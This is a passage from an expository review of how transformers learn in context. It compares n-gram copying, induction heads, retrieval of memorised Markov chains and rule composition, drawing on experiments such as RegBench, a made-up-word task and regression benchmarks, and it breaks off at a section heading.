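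Suppose that B follows X A with probability 0.9 and Y A with probability 0.1, and that the two contexts are equally common. A model that computes bigrams gives B a probability of 0.5 after A, which is 0.4 too low in the first context and 0.4 too high in the second. To improve, it would have to raise the first prediction and lower the second. But it ignores the token before A, so a small change to any weight moves both predictions together, and the benefit in one context cancels the harm in the other.

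In Varre and colleagues' own experiment, the source generated each token from the previous two, and the prompts had 32 tokens. Both heads in the first layer began by attending evenly to all earlier tokens. During the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, which is enough for a bigram solution but makes one head redundant. One head then shifted its attention to the token two positions back, and the model reached the trigram solution.

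The proof explains why a model that has learned to predict with a shorter n-gram will keep doing so for a while. It doesn't establish that a model must go through this stage, or how long the stage will last. It also applies to a simplified transformer, in the limit of infinitely long prompts and perfectly sharp attention. Varre and colleagues acknowledge that on prompts of ordinary length, it isn't clear which predictor a transformer has learned by the end of training.

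### Mixing matches of different lengths

D'Angelo and colleagues have since partly answered that question for small transformers. Their formula for softened matching extends to longer contexts by giving each earlier position a weight of e^(βm), where m is the number of tokens just before it that match the current context.

With a context of two tokens, a circuit given the sequence A B A C A B A compares the final B A with each earlier pair. The C follows another B A, so its weight is e^(2β). The second B follows C A, which matches only in the A, so its weight is e^β. Three As follow pairs that match in neither position, so each has a weight of 1. The first two tokens are left out because they have no full context. With β = 2, the probabilities are about 0.84 for C, 0.11 for B and 0.05 for A. As β grows, the probability of C approaches 1, which is the probability the in-context trigram gives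 it.

Classical interpolation also mixes n-grams of several lengths, but usually in fixed proportions, whereas the circuit's proportions depend on the prompt. Full matches have the most weight when the prompt contains many of them, and the circuit relies on partial matches if there are none, much as in backoff. The circuit can also use a match with a gap, such as one on the older token alone, so it resembles an in-context version of Nguyen's wildcard rules.

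For add-one smoothing, the circuit must also give every token some probability, whatever the context. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a special token at the start of the text can provide this. Suppose this token's vector is an equal mix of A, B and C, and the matching head gives it as much attention as three exact matches combined. With a one-token context and sharp attention, this is equivalent to adding one to each count, and the circuit outputs exactly 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A.

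The tests of these mechanisms used Markov chains with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which each token depends on the previous two. When the probabilities were drawn independently for each context, transformers without a start token used partial matches to come close to the performance of the best possible predictor. Those with a start token used it to add to the counts and did about as well.

The researchers then changed the source so that contexts with the same most recent token had similar next-token probabilities. A partial match now gave evidence about the full context, and the trained transformers beat every version of smoothing that adds a fixed constant. The transformers also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the older token, which suits this source.

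A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers, one for each context token, did as well on this task as the trained transformers. Its attention patterns also matched theirs, so partial matching probably explains most of what the trained models do here. However, the task used five tokens and a source designed around short contexts, so the models had little else to learn.

### Languages that n-grams can only approximate

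Counting is no longer the correct solution if the next symbol can depend on something further back than the n-gram's context. *In-Context Language Learning* studies sources of this kind, called finite automata. An automaton is always in one of a limited number of states. Each state allows certain symbols, and generating a symbol moves the automaton to another state. The set of strings it can generate is a regular language.

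For example, an automaton might write p or q, then the pair x y any number of times, then repeat the opening letter and start again. The next symbol can be x or p after p x y x y, and x or q after q x y x y. A trigram model conditions only on the final x y, so it must divide its probability between p and q. A longer context fails in the same way once there are enough repetitions to fill it. A predictor that tracked the automaton's state would avoid this error.

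The paper's benchmark, RegBench, consists of random automata with 4 to 12 states. Each state allows up to four symbols, all equally likely. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton and averages about 380 symbols. None of the test automata occur in training.

The best predictor would consider every automaton that might have generated the prompt and weight each by how well it fits the prompt. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this, so the researchers used two simpler baselines, an in-context n-gram model with backoff and the Baum–Welch algorithm. Baum–Welch tries to reconstruct the automaton by starting with a guess at the probabilities of moving between states, estimating which state produced each symbol, revising the probabilities to fit those estimates, and repeating the last two steps.

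The researchers also trained a small neural network that receives the prompt's unigram, bigram and trigram distributions and nothing else. It learns how to combine them from the same training data as the transformer. They then measured the total variation distance between each of these predictors and a transformer with 12 layers, over the first 100 tokens of the test prompts:

| Predictor | Average distance from the transformer |
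|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of n-gram counts | 0.16 |
| In-context trigram | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| True language | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions are closer to those of short n-gram models than to those of an algorithm that searches for the automaton. A two-layer transformer was closer to the bigram (0.20) than to the trigram (0.25), as expected if depth allows longer matches.

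Some of the 0.36 distance from the true language probably reflects how little the early part of a prompt reveals, rather than a failing of the model. No predictor can determine the language from a few dozen symbols, so even the best possible one would be some distance from it, and might also be closer to the trigram than to the true language. Over whole test prompts, a transformer trained on the same number of examples was only 0.20 from the true probabilities.

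Baum–Welch is also only one way of inferring an automaton. It returns a single set of probabilities, which may not be the best fit, and it works from the prompt alone. A transformer can learn from its training set what the automata have in common, for instance that the allowed symbols in a state are equally likely. If one state has produced B twice and C once, a raw count gives 2/3 and 1/3, and nothing in Baum–Welch corrects this. A predictor with the information from training will move towards 1/2 for each. The distance of 0.31 is therefore much weaker evidence against tracking states in general than against this method.

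The learned reweighting is a fairer control because it has the same training data as the transformer. It uses only short counts from the prompt, yet it comes closest to the transformer and also predicts well. Transformers with enough training data predicted the true probabilities more accurately than plain n-grams did, and this result suggests that most of that advantage could come from using short counts better. Training a second transformer from different starting weights would help to interpret the remaining difference of 0.16. If the two transformers also differed by about 0.16, another mechanism would have little left to explain.

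The best evidence for something beyond n-grams comes from probes. The researchers trained small networks to decide, from the transformer's internal vectors at two positions, whether the automaton had been in the same state at both. These probes worked better on transformers than on the other designs the researchers tested. However, the last two symbols often narrow down the state, so a probe would also have some success on a model that stored only recent symbols. A better test would use pairs of positions with the same recent symbols but different states, such as the ends of p x y x y and q x y x y. In the attention patterns the researchers inspected, the head that matches two-token contexts did not appear to favour tokens from the same state.

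### Retrieving a stored source or inferring a new one

In these experiments the test sources were new, so a model could not have retrieved them from its weights. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made retrieval possible by fixing a set of Markov chains before training and drawing every training sequence from one of them. The number of chains ranged from 4 to 2,048, each with ten different tokens, and the sequences had 512 tokens. A two-layer transformer could succeed either by counting within the prompt or by memorising the chains and identifying which one had generated the prompt.

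Park and colleagues describe four algorithms. Each uses either unigram or bigram statistics of the prompt, and either retrieves chains seen in training or infers the probabilities from the prompt alone.

Let T_n(i → j) be the probability that j follows i in trained chain n, π_n(j) the long-run share of j in that chain, and p_n the share of training sequences that come from it. Both retrieval algorithms give each trained chain a weight w_n according to its fit to the prompt x_1, …, x_t. With unigram statistics the weight is proportional to

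p_n × π_n(x_1) × π_n(x_2) × … × π_n(x_t)

and with bigram statistics it is proportional to

p_n × T_n(x_1 → x_2) × … × T_n(x_(t−1) → x_t)

After the weights have been scaled to add up to one, the prediction is the weighted average of what the chains predict after the last token:

P(j) = Σ_n w_n T_n(x_t → j)

The two inference algorithms are simpler. Unigram inference assigns each token a probability equal to its share of the prompt, count(j) / t. Bigram inference uses bigram counts with add-one smoothing.

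For a worked example, suppose that training used only two chains, equally often. In the first, B follows A with a probability of 0.8 and C with 0.2, while A always follows B and C. In the second, every token has a probability of 1/3 at every step. The table gives the predictions after A B A C A B A, and after a shuffled version of the same tokens that also ends in A:

| Algorithm | A B A C A B A | A A A B B C A |
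|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | A 0.10, B 0.65, C 0.24 | unchanged |
| Bigram retrieval | A 0.00, B 0.80, C 0.20 | A 0.33, B 0.33, C 0.33 |
| Unigram inference | A 0.57, B 0.29, C 0.14 | unchanged |
| Bigram inference | A 0.17, B 0.50, C 0.33 | A 0.50, B 0.33, C 0.17 |

Shuffling a prompt keeps the count of each token but destroys the order. This doesn't change the predictions of either unigram algorithm, but it changes those of both bigram algorithms. Bigram retrieval changes most, because the shuffled prompt has two As in a row and so can't have come from the first chain, which never produces them. Park and colleagues shuffled their prompts and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

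A second test separates retrieval from inference. The researchers gave the model a sequence from a chain outside the training set and used its predictions to work out the table of probabilities it was using. They checked whether this table was closer to those of the training chains than to those of an equally large set of new random chains. It should be closer to the training chains if the model retrieves, but not if the model infers everything from the prompt.

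Models trained on few chains relied on retrieval, while those trained on many relied on inference and, with enough training, switched from using unigrams to using bigrams. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains rose to about 64, then dropped abruptly. Above that number, the models did almost as well on new chains as on trained ones.

The models did not always keep this ability. With 128 training chains, the induction circuit appeared after about 600 steps, and the error fell on both trained and new chains. As training continued, the model returned to retrieval, and the error rose again on new chains but not on trained ones.

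Every training step used newly generated sequences, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. Retrieval is the better method for the chains in the training set. In a prompt of 400 tokens, each of the ten possible tokens occurs about 40 times, and an estimate of a 0.1 probability from 40 cases is typically off by about 0.05. The same 400 tokens are usually more than enough to identify one chain out of 128, and a model that has memorised that chain can then use its exact probabilities. Training rewards this small advantage, even though the resulting model does worse on any chain outside the set.

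Park and colleagues also fitted a weighted average of the four algorithms to each model's predictions, and the fit was almost perfect. This is stronger evidence than Nguyen's agreement figures because the weights are the same for every prompt. Park and colleagues fitted the weights on trained chains only, then used them to predict the error on new chains, including its later rise. These predictions would probably have failed if the close fit came only from having four adjustable weights.

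Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the trained chains from the feed-forward layers during the retrieval phases, including after the later return to retrieval, but not while bigram inference dominated.

The threshold of 64 chains is specific to this set-up. When Park and colleagues made the model's internal vectors four times as long, bigram inference appeared only with 16 times as many chains, presumably because a larger model can memorise more of them. When they reduced the number of different tokens to two, each chain became so easy to memorise that retrieval still dominated with 2,048 chains.

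In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) found a similar transition with 30 different tokens, but their smallest models neither memorised the chains nor learned to count. A model thus has to be large enough to form the circuit, and extra size then also makes retrieval easier. To avoid needing many chains, they trained on a single one and shuffled its token labels at random for every sequence. This prevented the model from memorising the chain and gave results comparable to training on a new chain each time.

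On long prompts from the training chains, retrieval and bigram inference give similar predictions, so if a model's predictions closely matched those of an in-context bigram, that would not show which method the model was using.

### From small models to natural text

*In-Context Language Learning* gives the most direct evidence that these findings carry over to natural text. The researchers found heads that match two-token contexts in transformers trained on RegBench, then built fixed versions of them. A fixed head attends equally to every earlier position that comes right after an occurrence of the most recent one, two or three tokens. The model learns only how to use the information at those positions.

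They first added these heads to RetNet and GLA, two designs that compress the earlier text instead of attending to each token separately. On RegBench, GLA's distance from the true probabilities fell from 0.62 to 0.30 with one-token matching, and to 0.21 when two-token matching was added. Adding three-token matching barely reduced it further, leaving it about the same as the transformer's.

The same heads helped on natural text. The researchers trained models with 340 million weights on 7 billion tokens from a collection of web pages, books and other text. Adding the heads to a transformer lowered its perplexity by 6.7%, from 16.96 to 15.82. In GLA, the full set lowered perplexity from 15.65 to 15.24, about four times the gain from heads that match a single token. Counts from the prompt therefore help predict real text, and longer matches improve predictions beyond what one-token copying can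 achieve. Because the transformer improved when the heads were built in, it can't have been making full use of such counts on its own. The experiment doesn't show whether a much larger model would, or how much of its success would depend on the counts.

Natural text also needs a different kind of smoothing. If "Levin" has followed "Barack" on all three earlier occasions in the story about Barack Levin, add-one smoothing with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give "Levin" a probability of 4/50,003, or less than one in 10,000. The rule is right for chains whose rows are uniformly random, but in English only a handful of words are plausible after a first name. A sensible predictor would combine the counts in the prompt with what is usual in the language. A good fit to smoothed in-context counts therefore fully accounts for a model trained on random chains, but could only partly account for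 one trained on English.

Some artificial tasks combine knowledge from training with information in the prompt. Edelman and colleagues describe one by Bietti and colleagues in which every sequence comes from the same Markov chain, except after certain trigger tokens. Within a sequence, the same token always follows a given trigger, but that token varies between sequences. A model has to store the chain's bigrams in its weights and copy the tokens that follow the triggers from earlier in the prompt. This is closer to the situation of a language model that has learned "Barack Obama" in training and is given a text about Barack Levin.

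The boundary between retrieval and inference is hard to apply to models trained on natural text. Such text is far more varied than 64 Markov chains, which favours inference, but large models can memorise far more, which favours retrieval. Ordinary documents also don't come from a countable set of sources, so there is no number of sources to compare with a threshold. Park and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, and that it may be impossible to make claims about it that hold in every setting. The return to retrieval suggests repeating tests on unfamiliar material as training continues, because performance on that material can decline while the training loss improves.

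Even within artificial tasks, a model that matches the right count may have learned something narrower than counting. Lepage and colleagues trained transformers on chains with 30 different tokens and tested them on chains with fewer. This should be no harder for a general counting procedure, but the models' predictions got worse relative to the smoothed count, as they did on chains whose probabilities were more evenly spread than in training. When the researchers instead gave the tokens new random vectors in every sequence, so that the model couldn't rely on fixed identities, its predictions stayed close to the smoothed count even with more than twice as many tokens as in training. The models with fixed vectors had also formed an induction circuit and predicted new chains well when these were like the training chains, so neither the circuit nor those good predictions guarantee that a model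 will keep counting correctly when the source changes.

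## Prompts on which copying and the rule give different answers

Unlike in experiments with Markov chains, researchers can rarely choose a large language model's training data, but they can choose its prompts. To find out whether a model copies an answer or applies a rule, they need prompts on which the two strategies give different answers. If the copied answer is also correct, a model that always copies will score 100%, however many prompts they use.

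### The made-up-word task

Yang and colleagues designed their made-up-word task to meet this requirement. A shortened version of a prompt looks like this:

| Words | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The first four lines define the endings and so imply *wug-or-nak*, while copying from "big one zud" gives *wug-or-um*. "Small many vok" shares as many words with the query, but Yang and colleagues treat "big one zud" as the closest example because it shares the first requested word, and therefore the first ending. The real prompts contain two examples of each kind of line, in shuffled order.

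An in-context n-gram model also predicts *um*. If hyphens and endings are separate tokens, a hyphen follows *or* only once earlier in the prompt, in *zud-or-um*, so the trigram model gives *um* a probability of 1 after *wug-or-*. Models with longer contexts back off to the same match. Even raw frequency slightly favours *um*, which occurs three times in the prompt, while *nak* occurs twice. A preference for *wug-or-um* is therefore a sign of copying, but it doesn't show which copying rule the language model uses.

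Yang and colleagues measure this preference with a copy probability:

P(copy) = p(copied form) / (p(copied form) + p(correct form))

If a model gives *wug-or-um* a probability of 0.06 and *wug-or-nak* 0.02, P(copy) is 0.75. P(copy) compares only these two forms, so a model can have a high P(copy) and still rarely write the copied form. The researchers therefore also record how often the correct form is the most probable of the four possible pairs of endings (25% by chance) and how often the model writes it without seeing any options.

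### Six models that copy and eight that compose

They tested 17 models on 320 prompts. Six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had one of at most 0.30, and three fell between. A selection:

| Model (number of weights) | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written | Copied form written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (410 million) | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
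| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The Pythia models score far below the 25% expected from guessing, which is evidence of copying because the task makes the copied answer wrong. The larger OLMo-2 model's modest 30% instead comes from writing only one ending on 63% of prompts.

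Size doesn't explain the split between the groups, since the largest Pythia model copies while a Qwen3 model with a seventh as many weights composes. Within some families, though, larger models copy less. P(copy) falls from 0.86 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.02 in the largest, and it also falls with size in OLMo-2 and Qwen3. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, far fewer than OLMo-2, but long training isn't enough, because OLMoE, a model related to OLMo-2, still failed the task after 5 trillion tokens.

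The results partly depend on how the tokenizer divides words. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with real Southern Quechua noun endings that mark possessor and grammatical case. When each ending was a separate token, the models kept roughly the same order. In standard spelling, the tokenizer often merges part of the stem with an ending, and eight of the ten models then ranked the correct form first on no more than 10% of prompts. Even the larger Qwen3 model ranked it first on only 42%.

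### Which part of the prompt controls the answer

P(copy) measures which answer a model prefers, but not which words in the prompt produce that preference. To find out, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to selected words. The words stayed in the prompt, and other positions could still attend to them.

In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the copied form was typically about eight times as probable as the correct one. Blocking the *um* endings in the closest examples made the correct form about thirteen times as probable as the copied one. In the larger Qwen3 model, the word "many" in the query mattered most. Blocking it changed the odds from several thousand to one in favour of the correct form to about four to one against it. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect in either model.

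Deleting the closest examples also made that Pythia model prefer the correct form. This is weaker evidence that the model copies from those examples in particular, because deleting them also makes *um* and *nak* equally frequent in the prompt.

Copying models use the query. In another intervention, the researchers took a prompt whose query was a combination already shown in the prompt. They replaced the internal vectors at one of its words with those from a prompt that had the opposite word, such as "many" instead of "one". If the new combination also appeared in the original prompt, the Pythia models produced the right form 59% to 69% of the time. If it didn't, they did so at most 8% of the time, compared with 91% for the larger Qwen3 model. The Pythia models can therefore identify the combination in the query and copy its form from an example, but they can rarely produce the right form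 without one.

### How the change happens in training

Saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, the version with 7 billion weights, show these abilities appearing at different times:

| Training tokens | Change in OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | reliably copies the requested stem |
| 76 billion | usually gives the right ending for size words such as "big" |
| 224 billion | writes half of the combinations shown in the prompt |
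| 336–630 billion | the requested word begins to affect the answer more than the copied ending does |
| 338 billion | usually gives the right ending for number words such as "many" |
| about 1.5 trillion | ranks the correct new combination first more often than chance |
| about 3.6 trillion | writes the correct new combination on 15% of prompts |

The requested word thus comes to control the model's answers long before accuracy rises above chance. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would see the model fail throughout this period and miss the change in what its answers depend on.

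Part of the delay comes from how performance is measured. A prompt counts as correct only when the model gives the correct form a higher probability than each of the three alternatives, so the probabilities can shift a long way before accuracy changes. The timing also depends on the thresholds. The final row requires success on only 15% of prompts, and with new prompts the model passed chance at about 1.8 trillion tokens.

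The task doesn't require this order. When Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model directly on such prompts, accuracy and control by the requested word both changed within about 20 training steps. When they replaced the endings with arbitrary codes, OLMo-2-7B began to score above chance at about 143 billion tokens, around when control by the requested word changed.

Results from other models give some support for the original order. Of the 17 training runs studied, seven ended with above-chance accuracy. OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3 and Comma met all the criteria for control changing before accuracy passed chance, but an older OLMo model passed chance before control had settled. None of the other ten runs reached lasting control by the requested word.

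### Training a model to compose

Yang and colleagues then continued training SmolLM2, a family of small open models, to find out what makes a model combine words and endings instead of copying. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, they replaced 3% of the training text with synthetic documents that define endings, ask for combinations and give the answers. The words and endings differed from those in the test. The model wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts after 50 million tokens of the mixed text, and on 99% after a billion. When trained on ordinary text alone, the model stayed at about 1%. Real passages that define a term and later use it didn't help.

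A smaller SmolLM2 model learned to produce combinations of endings it had not seen, even when every combination requested in its training documents also appeared on another stem. It could have answered all the questions in those documents by copying a complete pattern of endings. The documents worked about as well as ones that requested unseen combinations, so practice with unseen combinations wasn't necessary.

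Suppressing copying was much less effective. The researchers penalised the smaller model whenever the ten heads that most favoured the copied form attended to the copied ending. Attention from these heads to that ending fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.01, and P(copy) ended at about 0.56, but the model never wrote the correct form. The result was similar when the researchers replaced the output of 16 induction heads in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model with output from other prompts. The model's success at writing combinations it had been shown fell from 81% to 56%, while its success with new ones rose only from 5% to 11%. These models had little hidden ability to compose, though copying may hide such an ability in others.

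Similar training on synthetic documents raised five larger models to between 91% and 100% on the made-up-word task, but didn't consistently improve their scores on other tests of composition. OLMo-2 lost 17 to 22 percentage points on SCAN, a standard test of translating commands into sequences of actions.

Another training set consisted of exercises that a language model wrote from real documents. Each exercise defined a label, term or rule and asked a question that depended on the definition. Training SmolLM2 on these exercises instead of the original documents raised its accuracy at classifying questions with made-up labels by 17.6 points, but did not change its performance on the made-up-word task. A model that follows new definitions in one format may therefore still copy in another.

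### Two copies instead of one

A sceptic could object that the model also produces *wug-or-nak* by copying. It may find the line that defines "big" and copy *or*, then find the line that defines "many" and copy *nak*. Neither lookup requires the model to understand how the language forms words.

Such a procedure would still meet the definition of novel composition, because it correctly combines known parts in a new way. It also does roughly what the rule requires, which is to add the ending for the first word and then the ending for the second. The objection is therefore about how sophisticated a model must be to succeed.

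Yang and colleagues' results are relevant to the objection but don't settle it. Deleting the lines that define the correct second ending only slightly weakened the larger Qwen3 model's preference for the correct form, so the preference doesn't depend much on those lines. But the model could also copy *nak* from "small many vok". When the researchers kept only the lines with two endings, OLMo-2-7B and the smaller Qwen3 model did worse than with any other variation of the prompt. Without the definitions, a model has to compare examples to work out which ending belongs to which word, and these two were less able to do that.

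A better test would need a rule whose correct output can't be pieced together from strings in the prompt. Suppose that the second ending takes the vowel of the first whenever two endings occur together. The examples would then be *gib-il-im*, *vok-il-nik* and *zud-or-om*, while the definitions would still give *um* for "one" and *nak* for "many". For "big many wug", each strategy would now give a different answer:

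| Strategy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Copy the second ending from "big one zud" | wug-or-om |
| Copy both endings from the definitions | wug-or-nak |
| Copy the second ending from "small many vok" | wug-or-nik |
| Apply the rule | wug-or-nok |

The ending *nok* appears nowhere in the prompt, so writing it would be good evidence that the model had worked out the vowel change. Failure to write it would be weaker evidence that the model had not worked out the change, because a model that receives *nak* as a single token may have trouble changing one of its letters.

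### Patterns made of random tokens

Yang and colleagues' prompts still contain ordinary English words, and a model may have learned useful associations with "one" and "many" in training. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, avoided most such associations by building patterns from randomly chosen tokens. The training corpus almost certainly doesn't contain these sequences, so a model can't complete them by recalling them.

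Their simplest task repeats the start of a sequence and asks for the token that came next. With ten-token sequences, every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights gave the right answer at least 98% of the time. This is strong evidence against recall from the corpus, but none against copying from the prompt, since any in-context n-gram would also succeed. Three other tasks are less straightforward:

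| Task | A simple rule that would work | Accuracy of Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sequence with different random tokens inserted | copy what followed the last token before | 65–71% with ten inserted tokens |
| Return the token at a fixed position in a list of four | none that repeats an earlier answer | 78%, 22%, 30% and 90%, by position |
| Give the label that goes with a token in a list | copy the label of an example with the same token | 99% with no distracting tokens, 67% with ten |

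In the task with inserted tokens, the last token of the prompt also appears just before the target in the first sequence. An in-context bigram would therefore get nearly every prompt right, with errors only from chance repetitions. Pythia-12B does considerably worse, so it doesn't reliably copy after one-token matches. It may depend more on longer matches, which the inserted tokens interrupt.

The position task better distinguishes copying from following the rule. Given "40 ids node → ids" and "Tim crane yes → crane", a model should complete "total mark Yolk" with "mark". Repeating an earlier answer would give "ids" or "crane". Pythia-12B did well when the target was the first or last of four tokens, but for the two middle positions it did about as well as a random choice from the list. It could have found the end positions from the punctuation around each list, so the results are only modest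 evidence that it learned a general rule about position.

### Why rare tokens are harder to copy

Niu and colleagues also found that models are worse at repeating sequences of rarer tokens. They estimated rarity from each token's number in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Common tokens tend to have lower numbers because the tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pairs of character sequences. Across 51 ranges of these numbers, the correlation between token number and accuracy was −0.76 for Pythia-12B, with similar values for several smaller models. These correlations measure how consistently accuracy declines as token number rises, but not the size of the decline.

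The effect of frequency on accuracy contradicts a strong reading of Olsson and colleagues' claim that the circuit completes a repeated pattern whatever the tokens are. On that reading, copying would work equally well for every token. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but isn't an independent symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that treats all tokens alike.

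The decline might occur because a copying circuit works less well with rare tokens. These tokens appear less often in training, so a model may represent them less well and have trouble recognising a match or turning the copied vector back into the right token. Rare tokens also start with a low probability, which copying has to raise above that of more common tokens. The decline doesn't show that models retrieve the sequences from memory, because the sequences are new whether their tokens are common or rare.

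The tokenizer's numbering is also an imperfect measure of frequency because, as Niu and colleagues note, developers often train tokenizers on different text from the model. Common complete words did better than tokens from any range of the numbering, which suggests that it also matters whether a token is a whole word or a fragment. Counts from an index of the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, would allow a more direct test of the effect of frequency.

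Niu and colleagues argue that larger models or longer training probably won't remove the decline, because the gap between common and rare tokens was similar at all sizes and stabilised after about 20,000 training steps. But their step-by-step results come only from Pythia. OLMo-2-7B began to shift from copying towards composition only after training on more tokens than Pythia was trained on in total, so a plateau in Pythia is weak evidence about models trained for much longer.

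### Copying labels from similar examples

In classification, copying the label of the most similar example in the prompt (the nearest neighbour) often gives the same answer as learning the task. Changing the labels makes the answers differ.

Lyu and colleagues compared prompts containing randomly chosen examples with prompts containing the examples most similar to the test item, giving each kind either correct or random labels. Replacing correct labels with random ones hurt performance more when the examples were similar. They call this the copying effect, and the wrongly labelled duplicates from their other experiment are an extreme case of it. The finding limits the conclusion of *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that labels matter little, since models may ignore the label of an unrelated review but repeat the label of a similar one.

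Tasks with an exact rule make the comparison with nearest neighbours clearer. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) tests models on functions that take a list of zeros and ones and return a single 0 or 1. For example, a function might return 1 if the first two digits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. If the prompt includes 1111111 with the answer 1 and the test input is 1011111, a nearest-neighbour method may repeat the 1 because the two lists differ in only one place, but the correct answer is 0.

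With up to seven inputs, all the models tested did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour baseline, and GPT-4 slightly beat it even with 15. The paper says the seven-input problem is still challenging because there are 2^128 possible functions, but this figure greatly overstates the difficulty for a learner that expects a simple rule. If the function returns 1 only when certain inputs have certain values, each input must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter, which leaves 3^7, or 2,187, possibilities.

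The paper also finds that GPT-2 can carry out the nearest-neighbour method. The researchers trained only the layers that read the input and produce the output, and kept the other weights fixed. They conclude that GPT-2 must have learned the necessary mechanism from ordinary text. A model that scores close to the baseline could therefore be using nearest neighbours, although similar scores alone wouldn't establish that.

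### Nearest neighbours and fitted lines

In regression, the answer is a number rather than a label. Suppose a prompt gives the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the outputs 5, 8, 11 and 14. The outputs lie on the line y = 3x + 2. The table compares this line with three nearest-neighbour methods on two new inputs:

| Method | Input 2.4 | Input 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest example's output | 8 | 14 |
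| Average the outputs of the two nearest | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Average the same two, weighted by 1/distance | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| Fit a line | 9.2 | 32 |

We can't tell from an answer of 9.2 for the first input whether a model fitted a line or took a weighted average. For an input of 10, the two methods give very different answers. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so no nearest-neighbour average can exceed 14. An answer near 32 would therefore rule out nearest-neighbour averaging.

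Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained for the purpose could learn linear functions from a prompt. In *From Words to Numbers* (2024), Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues gave existing language models 50 examples of numerical inputs and outputs and asked for the output for one more input. They repeated each test 100 times with new data, and gave the same examples to 70 nearest-neighbour methods that differed in number of neighbours, weighting and distance measure.

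Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet had smaller errors than all 70 methods on every dataset in this comparison. On every dataset but one, the nine best predictors were language models. In a wider set of tests, however, at least one of three standard nearest-neighbour methods beat Claude 3 Opus on data generated by randomly initialised neural networks.

Beating nearest neighbours doesn't show that a model has found the formula. One of the datasets follows a smooth, wavy curve for inputs between 0 and 100. With 50 examples, neighbouring inputs are about two units apart on average, so a model could do well by drawing a straight line between the points on either side of the new input, without knowing the sines and cosines that generate the curve.

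Better evidence comes from data in which the output is a linear function of just one of three inputs. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for ordinary linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for random forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees. The data contain no random noise, so linear regression's small error probably comes from rounding the numbers to two decimal places. Claude was almost as accurate as linear regression, which is hard to achieve by averaging the outputs of nearby examples. But this comparison covers only the size of the errors. A more direct test would compare each of Claude's predictions with those of the competing methods, especially on inputs outside the range of the examples.

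Asking the model how it got its answer cannot replace such a test, because its explanation may be wrong. When Vacareanu and colleagues allowed explanations, Claude 3 Opus wrote in one case that it had used the two nearest neighbours, examples 50 and 54, but the list had only 50 examples. In another case, it wrote out a linear formula and gave the result as 436.6, close to the true answer of 434.54, but the formula actually gives 4,070.7.

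### Recalled knowledge and examples in the prompt

A model might also succeed at regression because it already knows something about the data. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) call this knowledge retrieval, meaning recall from training rather than copying from the prompt. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on used-car prices, insurance costs and university admissions. Some prompts named the inputs, such as a car's mileage, while others called them "Feature 1" and "Feature 2". A third kind kept the names but replaced the example outputs with random numbers.

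The models predicted best with named inputs and correct outputs. They did better with examples whose inputs were anonymous than with named inputs and no examples, so they used the numbers in the prompt. Nafar and colleagues conclude that models combine learning from examples with recall. But "learning" in this comparison includes nearest-neighbour copying, which also works with anonymous inputs.

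The models' predictions were worst when the example outputs were random, particularly with 100 examples, so the models were following the outputs rather than relying on knowledge alone. The size of the errors could also help to distinguish copying from fitting. Suppose the true outputs have variance σ² and the random ones have the same mean and variance. Always predicting the mean gives an average squared error of σ². Copying the nearest example's random output gives about 2σ², because the variance of the difference between two unrelated numbers is the sum of their variances. A line fitted to 100 random outputs is almost flat, so its error is only a few per cent above σ². If a model's error rose towards 2σ² as random examples were added to the prompt, the model would probably be copying individual outputs. If the error stayed near σ², the model would more likely be averaging over many examples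 or fitting a trend.

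## Removing the copying mechanism or the incentive to copy

A model may give the same answers as a copying rule without copying. Researchers can test whether it depends on copying by disabling the attention heads that copy, or by training a model in a way that doesn't reward copying. If a task needs copying, either intervention should worsen performance on that task.

Disabling part of a model is called ablation. Performance can fall because the ablation damaged something that every task needs, so a common control is to disable the same number of randomly chosen heads. Performance can also stay high even though the model normally uses the disabled heads, because other heads can do the same job. The result also depends on how the heads are disabled. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, a value that later layers may never have received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the head's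 average output, which removes only the head's information about the current prompt.

### The 2022 case for induction heads

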